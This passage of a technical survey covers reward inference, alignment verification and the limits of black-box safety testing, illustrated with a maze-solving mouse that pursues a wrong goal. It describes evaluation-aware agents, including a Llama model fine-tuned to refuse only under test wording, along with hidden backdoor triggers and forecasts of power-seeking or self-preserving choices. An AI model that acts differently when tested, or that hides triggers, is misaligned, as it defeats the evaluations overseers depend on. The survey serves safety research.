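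With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy gives only 40 independent numbers, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however rich the data is.

Watching the agent in a second environment, or with a second discount factor, can remove this ambiguity about its reward. A short-sighted agent's choices mostly reflect immediate rewards, while a far-sighted agent's also reflect later ones, so comparing them separates the two. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to an added constant if they are *value-distinguishing*. Roughly, no change to the long-run values could alter the inferred rewards in the same way in both environments, except by adding a constant. This condition usually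 holds when different actions lead to sufficiently different places. It fails if the agent's actions don't affect where it goes next.

In a numerical test with 10 states and 5 actions, a reward function fitted to one policy with a discount factor of 0.95 reproduced that policy almost perfectly but was still wrong. Fitting to the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 as well recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

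Two environments are enough here, compared with up to 13 in the eight-state example, because each observation gives exact probabilities instead of yes-or-no choices. The observer also has to know λ, since doubling both λ and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. Developers also usually can't change the discount factor of a trained agent. Training a second agent with a different factor helps only if both agents end up with the same reward function, and the developer can't assume that they will.

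An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in new environments may not need to identify the reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied transition rules guarantee that even a partly identified reward transfers.

### Choosing environments for information

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use regret to choose the environment in which to watch an expert next. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average regret under that distribution and uses that regret as the environment's score. It picks the environment with the highest score. As in PAIRED, impossible environments score close to zero. If the highest score falls to zero, the average of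 the remaining reward functions gives an optimal policy in every available environment.

PAIRED's generator also looks for high regret, but that regret is the agent's loss under a reward function the designer already knows. Here, regret is the *observer's* loss from acting on an uncertain guess about the reward. If a mouse fetches the cheese in every maze, PAIRED's generator finds no more regret, but an observer might still not know why the mouse fetches it. PAIRED also keeps training the agent, so behaviour in the first level and the thousandth comes from different policies. An observer who wants to combine evidence from several environments has to stop training first.

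Regret can be low even in an environment that would reveal a lot about the agent's reward. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the mouse wants cheese and that it wants the episode to end. A maze with an exit one move away and cheese 100 moves away in the other direction would settle the question. But going to the cheese is optimal under the first hypothesis and only slow under the second, where it loses about 0.09. The average regret is under 0.05, so the method would give this maze a low priority. Kleine Buening and colleagues defend ignoring uncertainty that doesn't affect performance, which seems right for someone who wants to use the inferred reward in the available environments. It is less suitable for a reward certificate, because a difference that has little effect on performance in those environments could have a large effect elsewhere.

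In one maze experiment, an expert tried to reach the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. After watching two runs in each of three deliberately chosen mazes, the learner had located all three goals and the lava strips. Repeated runs in the same maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some were unsolvable.

The results on continuous control tasks are more mixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues inferred rewards from 50 demonstrations, trained new policies on those rewards, and tested them in environments the learner had not seen. They scored the policies on a scale where 0 is random performance and 100 is expert performance.

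| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments carefully helped in the maze and Swimmer tasks, but choosing them at random did slightly better in the other two, by margins within the experimental noise. Varying the environments seems to help more reliably than choosing them carefully. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions without inferring any reward scored 130.

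Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves ambiguity about the reward if a second environment allows comparisons that the first does not. Their algorithm greedily picks environments that add new comparisons. In a family of 6 by 6 grids, demonstrations from an average of four or five grids were enough for the learner to reach zero regret on grids it had never seen. But the algorithm is given the true reward, whereas an observer trying to discover an agent's reward would have to find such environments without it.

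The environment can be another player's policy rather than a physical layout. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner plays a game against the agent it is studying, and each change in the learner's policy gives that agent a new environment to respond to.

### Checking for one goal instead of finding it

A developer may only need to know whether an agent's reward function is close enough to the intended one. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, treat this as a separate problem from learning the reward function, and compare it to a driving test. They call an agent *ε-value aligned* in an environment if its regret under the human's reward function is at most ε from every starting state. Exact alignment means ε is zero.

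The basic test assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, such as "at the cheese" and "at the corner". For every state, the tester compares each action that is optimal under the intended goal with each one that is not. Each comparison gives one inequality, based on the difference in the features that follow from the two actions, and the agent's weights must satisfy every inequality. Each inequality confines the weights to a *half-space*, the region on one side of a plane.

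For example, suppose a mouse is one move from the corner and 12 moves from the cheese, and that reaching either ends the episode. Heading for the cheese yields 0.989 of the cheese feature after discounting, while stepping into the corner yields 1 of the corner feature. The inequality is:

0.989 × (cheese weight) − 1 × (corner weight) > 0

A mouse with weights of 1 for cheese and 0 for the corner passes this check. One with the weights reversed fails, and so does a mouse that cares about neither, because zero is not greater than zero. A mouse that values the corner half as much as the cheese rightly passes, since it would still go to the cheese, so the weights don't have to match the intended ones. Any agent that satisfies all the inequalities behaves correctly in that environment. However, the test can also fail an agent that behaves correctly. When several actions are optimal under the intended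 goal, an agent can fail by ranking one of them below a wrong action, even if it always takes another optimal action.

The tester can read the weights directly, work them out from the agent's rewards or values, or ask the agent which of two trajectories it prefers. Many of the inequalities are redundant, and in a small island-navigation example, two preference questions were enough. In a simulated driving task, the best tests reached 100% accuracy when a program with a known reward function supplied the human's preferences. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, accuracy reached 72%.

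Brown and colleagues also prove that two constructed environments can verify approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and the same intended reward. They reuse Amin and Singh's gambles, but the tester already knows what answer to expect and so does not need to search for it. If a state is worth 0.3 under the intended goal, the agent should decline a gamble worth slightly less in the first environment and take one worth slightly more in the second. If the agent chooses correctly in every state, its reward must be close enough to the intended one that its regret cannot exceed ε in any of these environments.

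The width of the band depends on the discount factor, because small differences in reward add up over time. The gambles must be within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the intended value. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that margin is 0.005, so the two gambles around an intended value of 0.3 are worth 0.295 and 0.305. With γ = 0.999, the margin is 0.00005. The theorem's statement allows environments with different discount factors, but the construction in the proof covers only discount factors up to the one the tester used to set the margin.

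The proof also relies on the unstated assumption that the agent's reward is not constant. An agent indifferent to everything could happen to make the right choices in both environments and then do anything elsewhere.

A tester learns less from watching individual actions than from seeing the policy. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment if the tester assumes nothing about how the agent chooses. For example, an agent that takes the right action 99% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of answering all 100 queries there correctly. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 299 queries, and no finite number reduces it to zero.

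### What these results assume about the agent

All the methods for inferring a reward assume that one fixed reward function explains the agent's behaviour in every environment. Without this assumption, the two-environment test shows only what the agent did in those two environments. The CoinRun agent shows how the assumption can fail, because its actor and critic favoured different things. Brown and Young's agents came closer to satisfying it, but didn't fully.

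The argument also assumes that the agent acts optimally in unfamiliar environments, which is a demanding assumption. A network trained only to walk through mazes may not have learned to account for a 30% chance of jumping to the best square, and an observer would misread its mistakes as a preference. Retraining it under the new rules requires a reward signal, which could replace the goal that the observer is trying to measure.

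One wrong answer makes the gamble search discard the half of the range that contains the true value, so even occasional mistakes are a serious problem. In the eight-state example, the second stage relies on 42 answers. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about one in three. Repeating each question helps with random errors but not with systematic ones. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues tolerates random errors by including them in its model of the expert. The result of Cao and colleagues requires the randomness to have a particular form, but it allows a partial check. In their 10-state example, 50 equations constrain 20 unknowns, so the equations will usually have no solution if the agent does not fit the model.

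Methods that test many states in one environment depend most on seeing the whole policy. If the observer sees only one run at a time, each run in the gamble search reveals a single choice. The eight-state example then needs up to 56 runs, even if the experimenter can choose where each one starts, and 1,000 states need almost 9,000. The two-environment test gives a certain result only if the tester can check every state and trust that the agent would choose the same way again. Amin and Singh's greedy method still works with partial observations, as does the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which uses individual runs from the start. But rewards in places the agent never reaches stay unknown, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for a single environment.

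If the agent reacts to being tested, none of these methods can support a conclusion about its behaviour in use, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents this difficulty as an impossibility result. The gamble environments are particularly vulnerable because they are unlike anything an agent would meet in ordinary use. Every square offers a lottery between the best and worst places the agent knows, so an agent that can recognise tests at all would probably recognise this one.

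## The case that passing tests only bounds failures where the tests were run

Regret bounds and inferred rewards are both used to draw conclusions about an agent's behaviour on levels where nobody has observed it. Sceptics reject these inferences because they think passing a test shows only what an agent does under the conditions of that test, and that claims about its behaviour elsewhere need some other kind of evidence.

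*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, by Igor Santos-Grueiro, states this view formally. It compares tests of an AI system's goals to black-box software testing, in which engineers check a program's outputs without seeing its code. Such testing can show that a program meets its specification on the inputs the engineers tried. Santos-Grueiro writes about language models, but the argument applies to any agent judged by its behaviour alone.

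### What the theorem proves

An *evaluation regime* is a finite test procedure that determines which interaction histories a tester could observe. For the mouse, a history is the sequence of things it saw and moves it made, and a regime might be 10,000 mazes with 128 moves allowed in each. A *hypothesis* is a complete account of how the agent behaves in every possible history, including those outside the regime.

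The theorem concerns two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour on every history in the regime but different behaviour somewhere outside it, so no test within the regime can distinguish them. For example, one hypothesis might be that the mouse always goes to the cheese, and the other that it goes to the cheese in the 10,000 test mazes and to the corner in all others.

The probability of any set of test results depends only on the test procedure and on what the agent does in the histories that the procedure can produce. The two hypotheses agree on all those histories, so they give every set of results the same probability. Any rule for passing or failing the agent therefore passes it with the same probability under either hypothesis.

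Santos-Grueiro calls the hypotheses that a test cannot distinguish from acceptable ones the *indistinguishability set*. Passing the test is evidence that the agent belongs to this set. A harder test can shrink the set, but under the theorem's assumptions it cannot reduce the set to a single hypothesis.

The paper also allows for *evaluation awareness*, meaning that the agent's behaviour depends on information correlated with whether a test is under way. This information must have non-zero *mutual information* with the regime (test or use). Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that 60% of test mazes and 40% of mazes in use have a grey border, and that the mouse is equally likely to be in either setting. Seeing the border raises the probability of a test from 50% to 60%. The mutual information is about 0.03 bits, where 1 bit would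 be enough to identify the setting with certainty.

Even a cue that weak satisfies the condition. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro adds that an agent may be able to combine weak cues over time. An agent that went with the majority of 101 independent cues, each as weak as the border, would identify the setting correctly about 98% of the time.

Two hypotheses that differ only on untested levels are enough for the proof, so it does not require evaluation awareness. Awareness creates a further problem, because a mouse that can tell when it is being tested could fetch the cheese in a maze during a test and ignore it in the same maze after deployment. Testing every level in Θ would leave no untested levels, but it would not rule out this behavior.

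### Two demonstrations

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated gridworld in which guardrails are always present during tests and sometimes missing in use. One agent behaves safely either way, while the other relies on the guardrails as a cue. In 100,000 test episodes, the safe agent failed 9 times and the cue-dependent agent 8 times. In 100,000 episodes of use, the safe agent failed 24 times and the cue-dependent agent 48,381 times.

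The other demonstration uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it to answer "refuse" when its instructions indicated a test and "comply" when they indicated ordinary use. On new prompts, with the instructions worded as in training, the model gave the intended answer every time. A tester who used only the test wording would have seen it refuse every time.

When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model gave the intended answer in 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). In two-thirds of cases it gave neither of the two expected answers. It answered "refuse" 458 times when the new wording announced a test and 501 times when it announced ordinary use, so it no longer distinguished between the two.

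Santos-Grueiro treats this drop as further evidence that good results in one test may not carry over even to a slightly different one. But the drop also means this model would have been easy to catch, since a tester who varied the wording would have seen strange answers most of the time. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to switch its behaviour when trained to, but not how often ordinary training has that effect.

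### How much depends on the hypotheses allowed

The theorem follows almost entirely from the assumption that the hypothesis space is rich enough to contain a suitable pair. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this and presents the result as conditional. If agents could only have very simple policies, such as ones without memory, tests might be enough to identify an agent's goal.

The theorem is therefore consistent with Cao and colleagues' proof that two environments can be enough to identify a reward function. Their proof covers only agents with one fixed reward function and a known kind of randomness, which excludes a mouse that treats 10,000 test mazes as exceptions. The disagreement is over which hypotheses a tester can reasonably exclude before testing.

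Training may favour simpler policies, which is one reason to exclude the mouse with 10,000 exceptions. Santos-Grueiro replies that the Llama model learned its conditional behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples. That reply is good for a switch that depends on one obvious cue and is rewarded in training, but weaker for exceptions that follow no simple rule. Brown and Young's agents also suggest that real agents are more regular than the theorem allows for, since their choices outside training were mostly predictable from one score per object. However, a regular agent can still have the wrong goal, and that goal can be as simple as "go to the corner".

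Tests can still find failures, compare systems and bound how badly an agent behaves within the tested regime. Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that testing is useless, or that agents which pass tests are deceptive. Test results apply only to the agent as it was when tested. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that models can be indistinguishable in black-box tests and still behave differently after an update, though it leaves open whether this happens in ordinary training.

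### Whether an adaptive generator escapes the theorem

The theorem still applies when an adaptive generator chooses each level based on how the agent did on earlier ones. Santos-Grueiro counts adaptive adversarial testing as another finite regime. The generator enlarges the set of tested histories, but the set stays finite and is usually a tiny part of all possible histories.

Which levels the generator picks matters more than how many. One maze with the cheese away from the corner is enough to expose a corner-seeking mouse, and a generator that moves the cheese around will soon find one. An adaptive generator helps more when the agent's failures follow a pattern that the generator can find.

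*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses a worst case with no such pattern. The agent fails on a hidden set of *trigger* levels and behaves exactly like a safe agent on all others. The triggers are scattered so that results on earlier levels give no information about where the next one is. If a share ε of levels are triggers, each new level has a chance ε of being one, whatever the tester's strategy. The chance of finding any trigger in *m* levels is therefore at most *m*ε. With 10,000 levels and one trigger per 100,000, that is at most 10%.

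Triggers scattered like this are also rare in use. Srivastava proves that, averaged over the possible ways of scattering them, their share is ε under any distribution of levels. Failures can be rare in tests and common in use only if something about use makes the triggers more likely. Srivastava gives a cryptographic example in which the people running the agent hold a secret key that lets them put a trigger in every input, while a tester without the key has almost no chance of finding one. A more ordinary example is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and is bought by someone who drives only in a snowy region.

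If triggers are much more common in use than in testing, random tests may provide very little information about the risk. Suppose one test level in 100,000 is a trigger, 90% of levels in use are triggers, and a trigger causes the unsafe agent the largest possible loss. Srivastava's bound then implies that any method of estimating the loss in use from 10,000 random test levels will have an average error of at least 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, for at least one of the two agents, safe or unsafe.

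More adversarial testing does not remove the cues that let an agent recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro argues that such testing shows testers a wider range of behaviour, but can also shift failures into situations the agent recognises as ordinary use. This matters in practice only if agents can recognise tests, an ability researchers have begun to measure in current language models.

### What a clean random sample supports

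Finite testing can bound an agent's failure rate if the agent stays fixed and the tester draws levels independently from a known distribution. If the agent fails on a share *p* of levels, the chance of no failures in *N* levels is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*). This falls to 5% when *pN* is ln 20, or about 3. After *N* levels without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. If *N* is 10,000, that limit is about 0.03%.

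A corner-seeking mouse could pass this test. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, the mouse's failure rate is 0.001%, well below the limit, so the tester's claim would be true. But the tester would probably never have seen the mouse on a distinguishing level. The same formula gives the number of levels needed for a 95% chance of including at least one distinguishing level.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Chance that 10,000 random levels include any | Levels needed for a 95% chance |
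|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | about 3,000,000 |

The 3/*N* bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled, unless the tester can limit how much the mixture of levels will change in use. If no level is more than *k* times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate on the test distribution. With *k* = 10, 10,000 clean levels would support a limit of 0.3%. But if distinguishing levels rise from one in 100,000 to 90%, *k* is 90,000 and the limit is 2,700%, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

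The 3/*N* bound doesn't apply to levels chosen by an adversarial generator, because they are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. A generator may produce 10,000 variations on one maze, which might provide little more evidence than a single test. Srivastava likewise notes that the exponential formula need not hold when earlier results influence the choice of later levels.

Results collected during training don't support the bound either, because the agent is still changing. To get the bound, a developer should stop training and test the agent on fresh random levels.

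An adversarial search that finds no failures may still be better evidence than a random sample that finds none, because the generator concentrated on environments where it predicted failures. But to turn that evidence into a limit on the agent's losses, the developer needs to know how much a perfect generator would have found. That amount is the δ in the bound for imperfect generators by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and a search that finds nothing does not show how large δ is.

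### Measuring the worst levels in a sample

Random sampling can also show how performance varies between levels, which an average hides. In *No Regrets*, a study mainly of how generators score levels, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) propose a test for this. They sample 10,000 random levels, keep only solvable ones in the sample, and run the agent ten times on each. They then select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates, run the agent on those again, and report the average success rate from the new runs. This measure resembles *conditional value at risk* in finance, which is the average loss in the worst α% of cases.

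The new runs are necessary because some levels look bad only by chance. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every level. Over ten runs on each of 10,000 levels, it will succeed exactly six times on about 112 levels and five or fewer times on about 16. The worst 1% of levels will therefore have an average success rate of about 58%, even though they are no harder than the rest. Running the agent on them again gives an average close to the true 90%.

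Suppose instead that a mouse always reaches the cheese on ordinary levels and always misses it on distinguishing levels, which make up one level in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 levels will contain about ten distinguishing levels. The mouse's average success rate will be 99.9%, but its success rate will be about 90% on the worst 1% of levels and about zero on the worst 0.1%. The tester can then examine those worst levels, where the common feature may be easy to see.

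In a simulated robot-navigation task, Rutherford and colleagues found that training methods with similar average success rates differed on their worst levels. In a standard maze task, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed test levels, but the paper's proposed method, which trains on levels the agent solves only some of the time, did significantly better on the worst random levels, a difference in robustness that the hand-designed levels did not reveal.

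The test still depends on what the sample contains. If only one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, nine samples out of ten will contain none, and the worst 1% of levels in those samples will all be ordinary. The test can also miss levels where failure is possible but uncommon. An agent that fails 5% of the time on a level has a 60% chance of succeeding in all ten initial runs, and the level is then unlikely to be among the worst. Rutherford and colleagues also warn that random generation may rarely produce a valid level in a very large level space.

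### Searching for rare failures and estimating their rate

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) combines adversarial search with an estimate of the failure rate, because confirming a failure rate below ε by random testing takes at least 1/ε episodes. For example, if a car company can tolerate only one at-fault accident per 100 million miles, it needs at least 100 million miles of test driving.

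The experiments used a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay standing. For each agent, a neural network trained on data from earlier, weaker versions predicted which starting conditions would lead to failure. The tester then ran the final agent from the conditions that looked most dangerous. The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 random episodes, but this search needed an average of 33 to find a fall. For driving, the figures were about 1,000 and 5. In the median case, the search needed 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for driving.

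A search that concentrates on dangerous conditions will find failures far more often than they would occur in use. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with *importance weights*. They weight each failure by the probability of its starting condition in the original distribution, divided by the probability that the search would pick that condition.

For example, suppose one maze in 100,000 is distinguishing and a search raises that share to one in two. Each failure on a distinguishing maze then has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.00002. If a corner-seeking mouse fails on 5,000 of 10,000 test mazes, its estimated failure rate is 5,000 × 0.00002 ÷ 10,000, or 0.001%, which matches the true rate.

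Estimating the failure rate with the weighted method saved fewer episodes than searching for a single failure, because an accurate rate has to account for every kind of failure. To estimate the rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, random testing needed 11,000 driving episodes and the weighted method needed 750. For the humanoid, random testing needed 510,000 episodes and the weighted method needed 15,000. The weights are valid only if the search has some chance of picking every condition in which the agent might fail. A generator that never moves the cheese out of the corner would give the mouse an estimated failure rate of zero, with or without weights.

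The method also assumes that the final agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions. It works well for skill because weaker agents fail more often and so provide more examples. A corner-seeking mouse, by contrast, may fail on every distinguishing level throughout training. If those levels are rare in the training data, its earlier versions provide few examples of this failure.

Uesato and colleagues also tested agents on the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one humanoid agent, even though random testing showed that the agent could still fall. The agent may have learned to handle those conditions without fixing the underlying weakness. The same could happen to an agent that trains repeatedly on a generator's store of difficult levels.

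### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A tester can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure before seeing one. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces harmful instructions once in 3,000 attempts will usually look safe in a single test, but its elicitation probability is higher than that of a query that never produces them.

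The forecast relies on how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of this probability tends to follow a power law, falling by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They estimate that factor from the ten highest probabilities in a test set and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries.

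Suppose the largest probability that any single query causes a failure is 0.0003 among 100 queries and 0.018 among 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 8 and 4, so the tenfold increase in queries halves the logarithm. If this pattern continues, the logarithm falls to 2 for 10,000 queries and 1 for 100,000, which gives largest probabilities of about 0.14 and 0.37. A test with 1,000 queries might therefore show no failures even though later queries are likely to include one that causes failures fairly often.

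Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their forecasts of the highest risk, the method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

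They also forecast the highest chance, across many sets of instructions, that a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test set had made the unwanted option the more likely choice, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

Jones and colleagues compare their forecasting method with deliberately searching for prompts that cause failures. A search may find failures too rare to occur in use, and it may miss others because it looks at the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. Forecasting avoids those problems but assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. It also needs enough test data to show the trend among the riskiest queries.

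If an agent's failures become gradually more likely from one level to the next, a tester can extrapolate from that trend, but a wrong goal may produce no such trend. Suppose a mouse always reaches cheese in the corner and never reaches it anywhere else. In a sample that contains only mazes with cheese in the corner, its failure probability is zero on every level, so the results give no sign that it will fail when the cheese is elsewhere.

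## Whether generators reach the levels where goals come apart

A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret until a generator moves the cheese away from the corner. If the generator never does, we learn nothing useful about that mouse from the regret guarantee, because any regret the search misses has to be added to the bound. Most current generators either select from a stream of random levels, sometimes editing the ones they keep, or learn to build levels from scratch.

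### Keeping random levels and editing them

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2021) introduced robust prioritised level replay, usually written PLR⊥. A simple program produces random levels, and the algorithm keeps a fixed number of them in a buffer. Before each round of training, a weighted coin flip decides which of two kinds of round to run.

- In a search round, the agent plays new random levels without learning from them. The algorithm estimates the agent's regret on each level and keeps those with the highest estimates, which push lower-scoring levels out of the buffer.
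- In a replay round, the agent plays levels from the buffer and learns from them, and the algorithm updates their regret estimates.

An earlier version of the algorithm also trained the agent in search rounds. Jiang and colleagues prove that this weakens the guarantee. If a share *q* of training uses random levels, the agent's largest regret at equilibrium can exceed the smallest achievable value by up to 2*q* times the range of possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and *q* at one half, the permitted excess is 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The excess disappears when *q* is zero, so training on less data gives a stronger guarantee, although nothing ensures that training reaches an equilibrium.

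PLR⊥ can keep only levels that the random program produces. It still beat PAIRED on mazes and car tracks. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because regret in those environments depends on only a few features of a level. They expect random search to do worse in larger level spaces, where useful levels are harder to find by chance.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added level editing. Its algorithm, ACCEL, makes a few random changes to levels the agent has just replayed, tests the agent on the edited copies without training it, and keeps the copies with high regret. One difficult level can therefore produce many others. ACCEL agents solved 53% of 51 by 51 mazes, which were much larger than the training mazes, while PLR⊥ agents solved 25%.

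ACCEL relies on small edits changing regret only a little. For a corner-seeking mouse, this usually holds for edits to the walls but not for edits that move the cheese. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze, adding a wall usually leaves regret near 1, so ACCEL can edit one such maze into many more. If the cheese is in the corner, regret stays near zero however the walls are arranged, then jumps to nearly 1 when the cheese moves off the mouse's route. The scores of corner mazes therefore can't guide the search towards mazes that would reveal the mouse's goal, so the search needs an edit that moves the cheese.

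### Testing generators on a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both algorithms in two cheese environments. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner of the maze. In the second, called Cheese on a Dish, the maze also contains a dish, and the cheese is usually on it. Reaching either object ends the episode, but only the cheese earns a reward, so "go to the dish" is the proxy goal. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids. The walls, the mouse and the cheese have one grid each, while the dish has six identical grids, which makes it more conspicuous than the cheese.

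In each environment, the researchers mixed levels from two programs that generate them randomly. One always put the cheese in the corner or on the dish, and the other placed it at random, which nearly always gave a distinguishing level. They varied the share of levels from the second program between 0.00001 and 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1. They trained mice for 200 million moves with domain randomisation, PLR⊥ or ACCEL, and tested each mouse on 256 levels from the second program.

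PLR⊥ and ACCEL each ran with two measures of regret. One was exact, because a shortest-path algorithm can calculate the best possible return in a small maze. The other was an estimate based on the highest return the mouse had achieved on that level.

In the main experiments, ACCEL made twelve edits to each maze, each of which added a wall, removed a wall or moved the mouse's starting square. None moved the cheese or the dish. This was a deliberate handicap, since the original version of ACCEL did move the goal. As a result, ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels from those it had already found, but it could not turn an ordinary level into one.

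The researchers also checked that low scores came from a wrong goal and not from a lack of skill. Mice that scored low on the test levels still did well on ordinary ones, and still reached the corner or the dish on the test levels.

### How rare is too rare

Mice trained by domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal in the corner environment until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough for them to pursue the right goal. A run of 200 million moves uses roughly 1.6 million mazes, so at 1%, a mouse in the corner environment trained on about 16,000 distinguishing mazes and still learned to go to the corner.

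The regret-based methods coped with much rarer levels. In the corner environment, all of them produced mice that went to the cheese at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000, in both environments. PLR⊥ with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods. (In a third environment, with keys and chests, errors in the regret estimates made ACCEL do worse than domain randomisation.)

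These methods worked because their generators chose distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would. But as distinguishing levels became rarer in the random program's output, the generators chose them less often too.

The experiment's settings show why editing helps. PLR⊥ ran about two search rounds for every replay round, with 256 mazes per round, so it examined roughly 3.1 million new mazes during training. At a rate of one in 100,000, about 31 of them were distinguishing. PLR⊥ could replay those 31 often from its 4,096-level buffer, but it could not edit them to make more.

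ACCEL examined half as many new mazes, so it found only about 16 distinguishing ones. However, its edits never moved the cheese, so nearly every edited copy of a distinguishing maze was also distinguishing. If the number of copies doubled each round, copies of a single maze would fill the buffer after twelve rounds.

The thresholds for domain randomisation are specific to these experiments. At a share of 0.1% in the dish environment, training beyond 200 million moves gradually corrected the wrong goal. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion moves did not make domain randomisation as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

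The results also depended on how conspicuous the dish was. When it appeared in only one grid, like the cheese, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Showing it in more grids made domain randomisation much more likely to produce the wrong goal but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The share needed depends partly on how easily the agent can learn the proxy, so a developer can't take 1% or 10% from these experiments as a safe share for another task.

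### Blind spots

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one mouse from each training set-up in the corner environment, keeping the walls and starting square fixed while trying the cheese in each of 122 positions. Mice generally handled more positions when distinguishing levels were more common in training or the generator was more advanced. But some training methods left particular cheese positions where the mouse still scored badly.

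Failing on a few levels barely lowers an agent's average success rate, but it can invalidate a guarantee about the agent's maximum regret. A mouse that always fails at 3 of the 122 positions and succeeds at the rest has a success rate of 97.5%, but its maximum regret is nearly 1.

ACCEL's edits may contribute to blind spots because each edited maze keeps its parent's cheese position. A buffer full of distinguishing mazes may therefore contain only a few different positions. At a share of one in 100,000, ACCEL found about 16 distinguishing mazes, which could have had at most about 16 cheese positions among them. ACCEL with exact regret still did well at this share, which suggests that a mouse can learn to go to the cheese from a small number of examples.

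Another experiment supports this. The researchers restricted the cheese in the distinguishing training levels to a square patch around the corner, then tested the mice with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Regret-based training sometimes produced mice that went to the cheese wherever it was, while domain randomisation did badly for every size of patch. So a generator evidently doesn't have to visit every distinguishing level, which would be impossible. But the theorem doesn't account for this kind of generalisation, which the blind spots show can fail.

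### What the edits can change

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also compared four versions of ACCEL that differed only in their edits. In the corner environment, "redrawing" the cheese means placing it at random with a probability equal to the share of distinguishing levels in training, and in the corner otherwise.

| Version | Edits to each maze | Effect on the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (main experiments) | 12 edits to the walls or the mouse's start | Never moves |
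| Binomial | 12 edits, each with a 1 in 12 chance of redrawing the cheese | Redrawn in about 65% of copies |
| Constant | 11 edits to the walls or start, then one redraw | Redrawn in every copy |
| Unrestricted | 11 edits to the walls or start, then one random move of the cheese | Moves to a random free square in every copy |

The constant version did worse than the identity version, and the binomial version came in between. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, redrawing the cheese's position puts it back in the corner at least 99% of the time. The constant version therefore loses most of the distinguishing levels it copies.

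The unrestricted version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels whatever the training share, under both measures of regret. It prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal even when the random program produced no distinguishing levels, a condition in which the other three versions had no way to make one.

This is the best evidence that a generator can find a wrong goal that the training distribution never exposes. But the search succeeded because a person had written an edit that moves the cheese to a random square. That person had to let the generator vary the cheese's position independently of the training distribution, but did not need to know that the mouse would learn to go to the corner.

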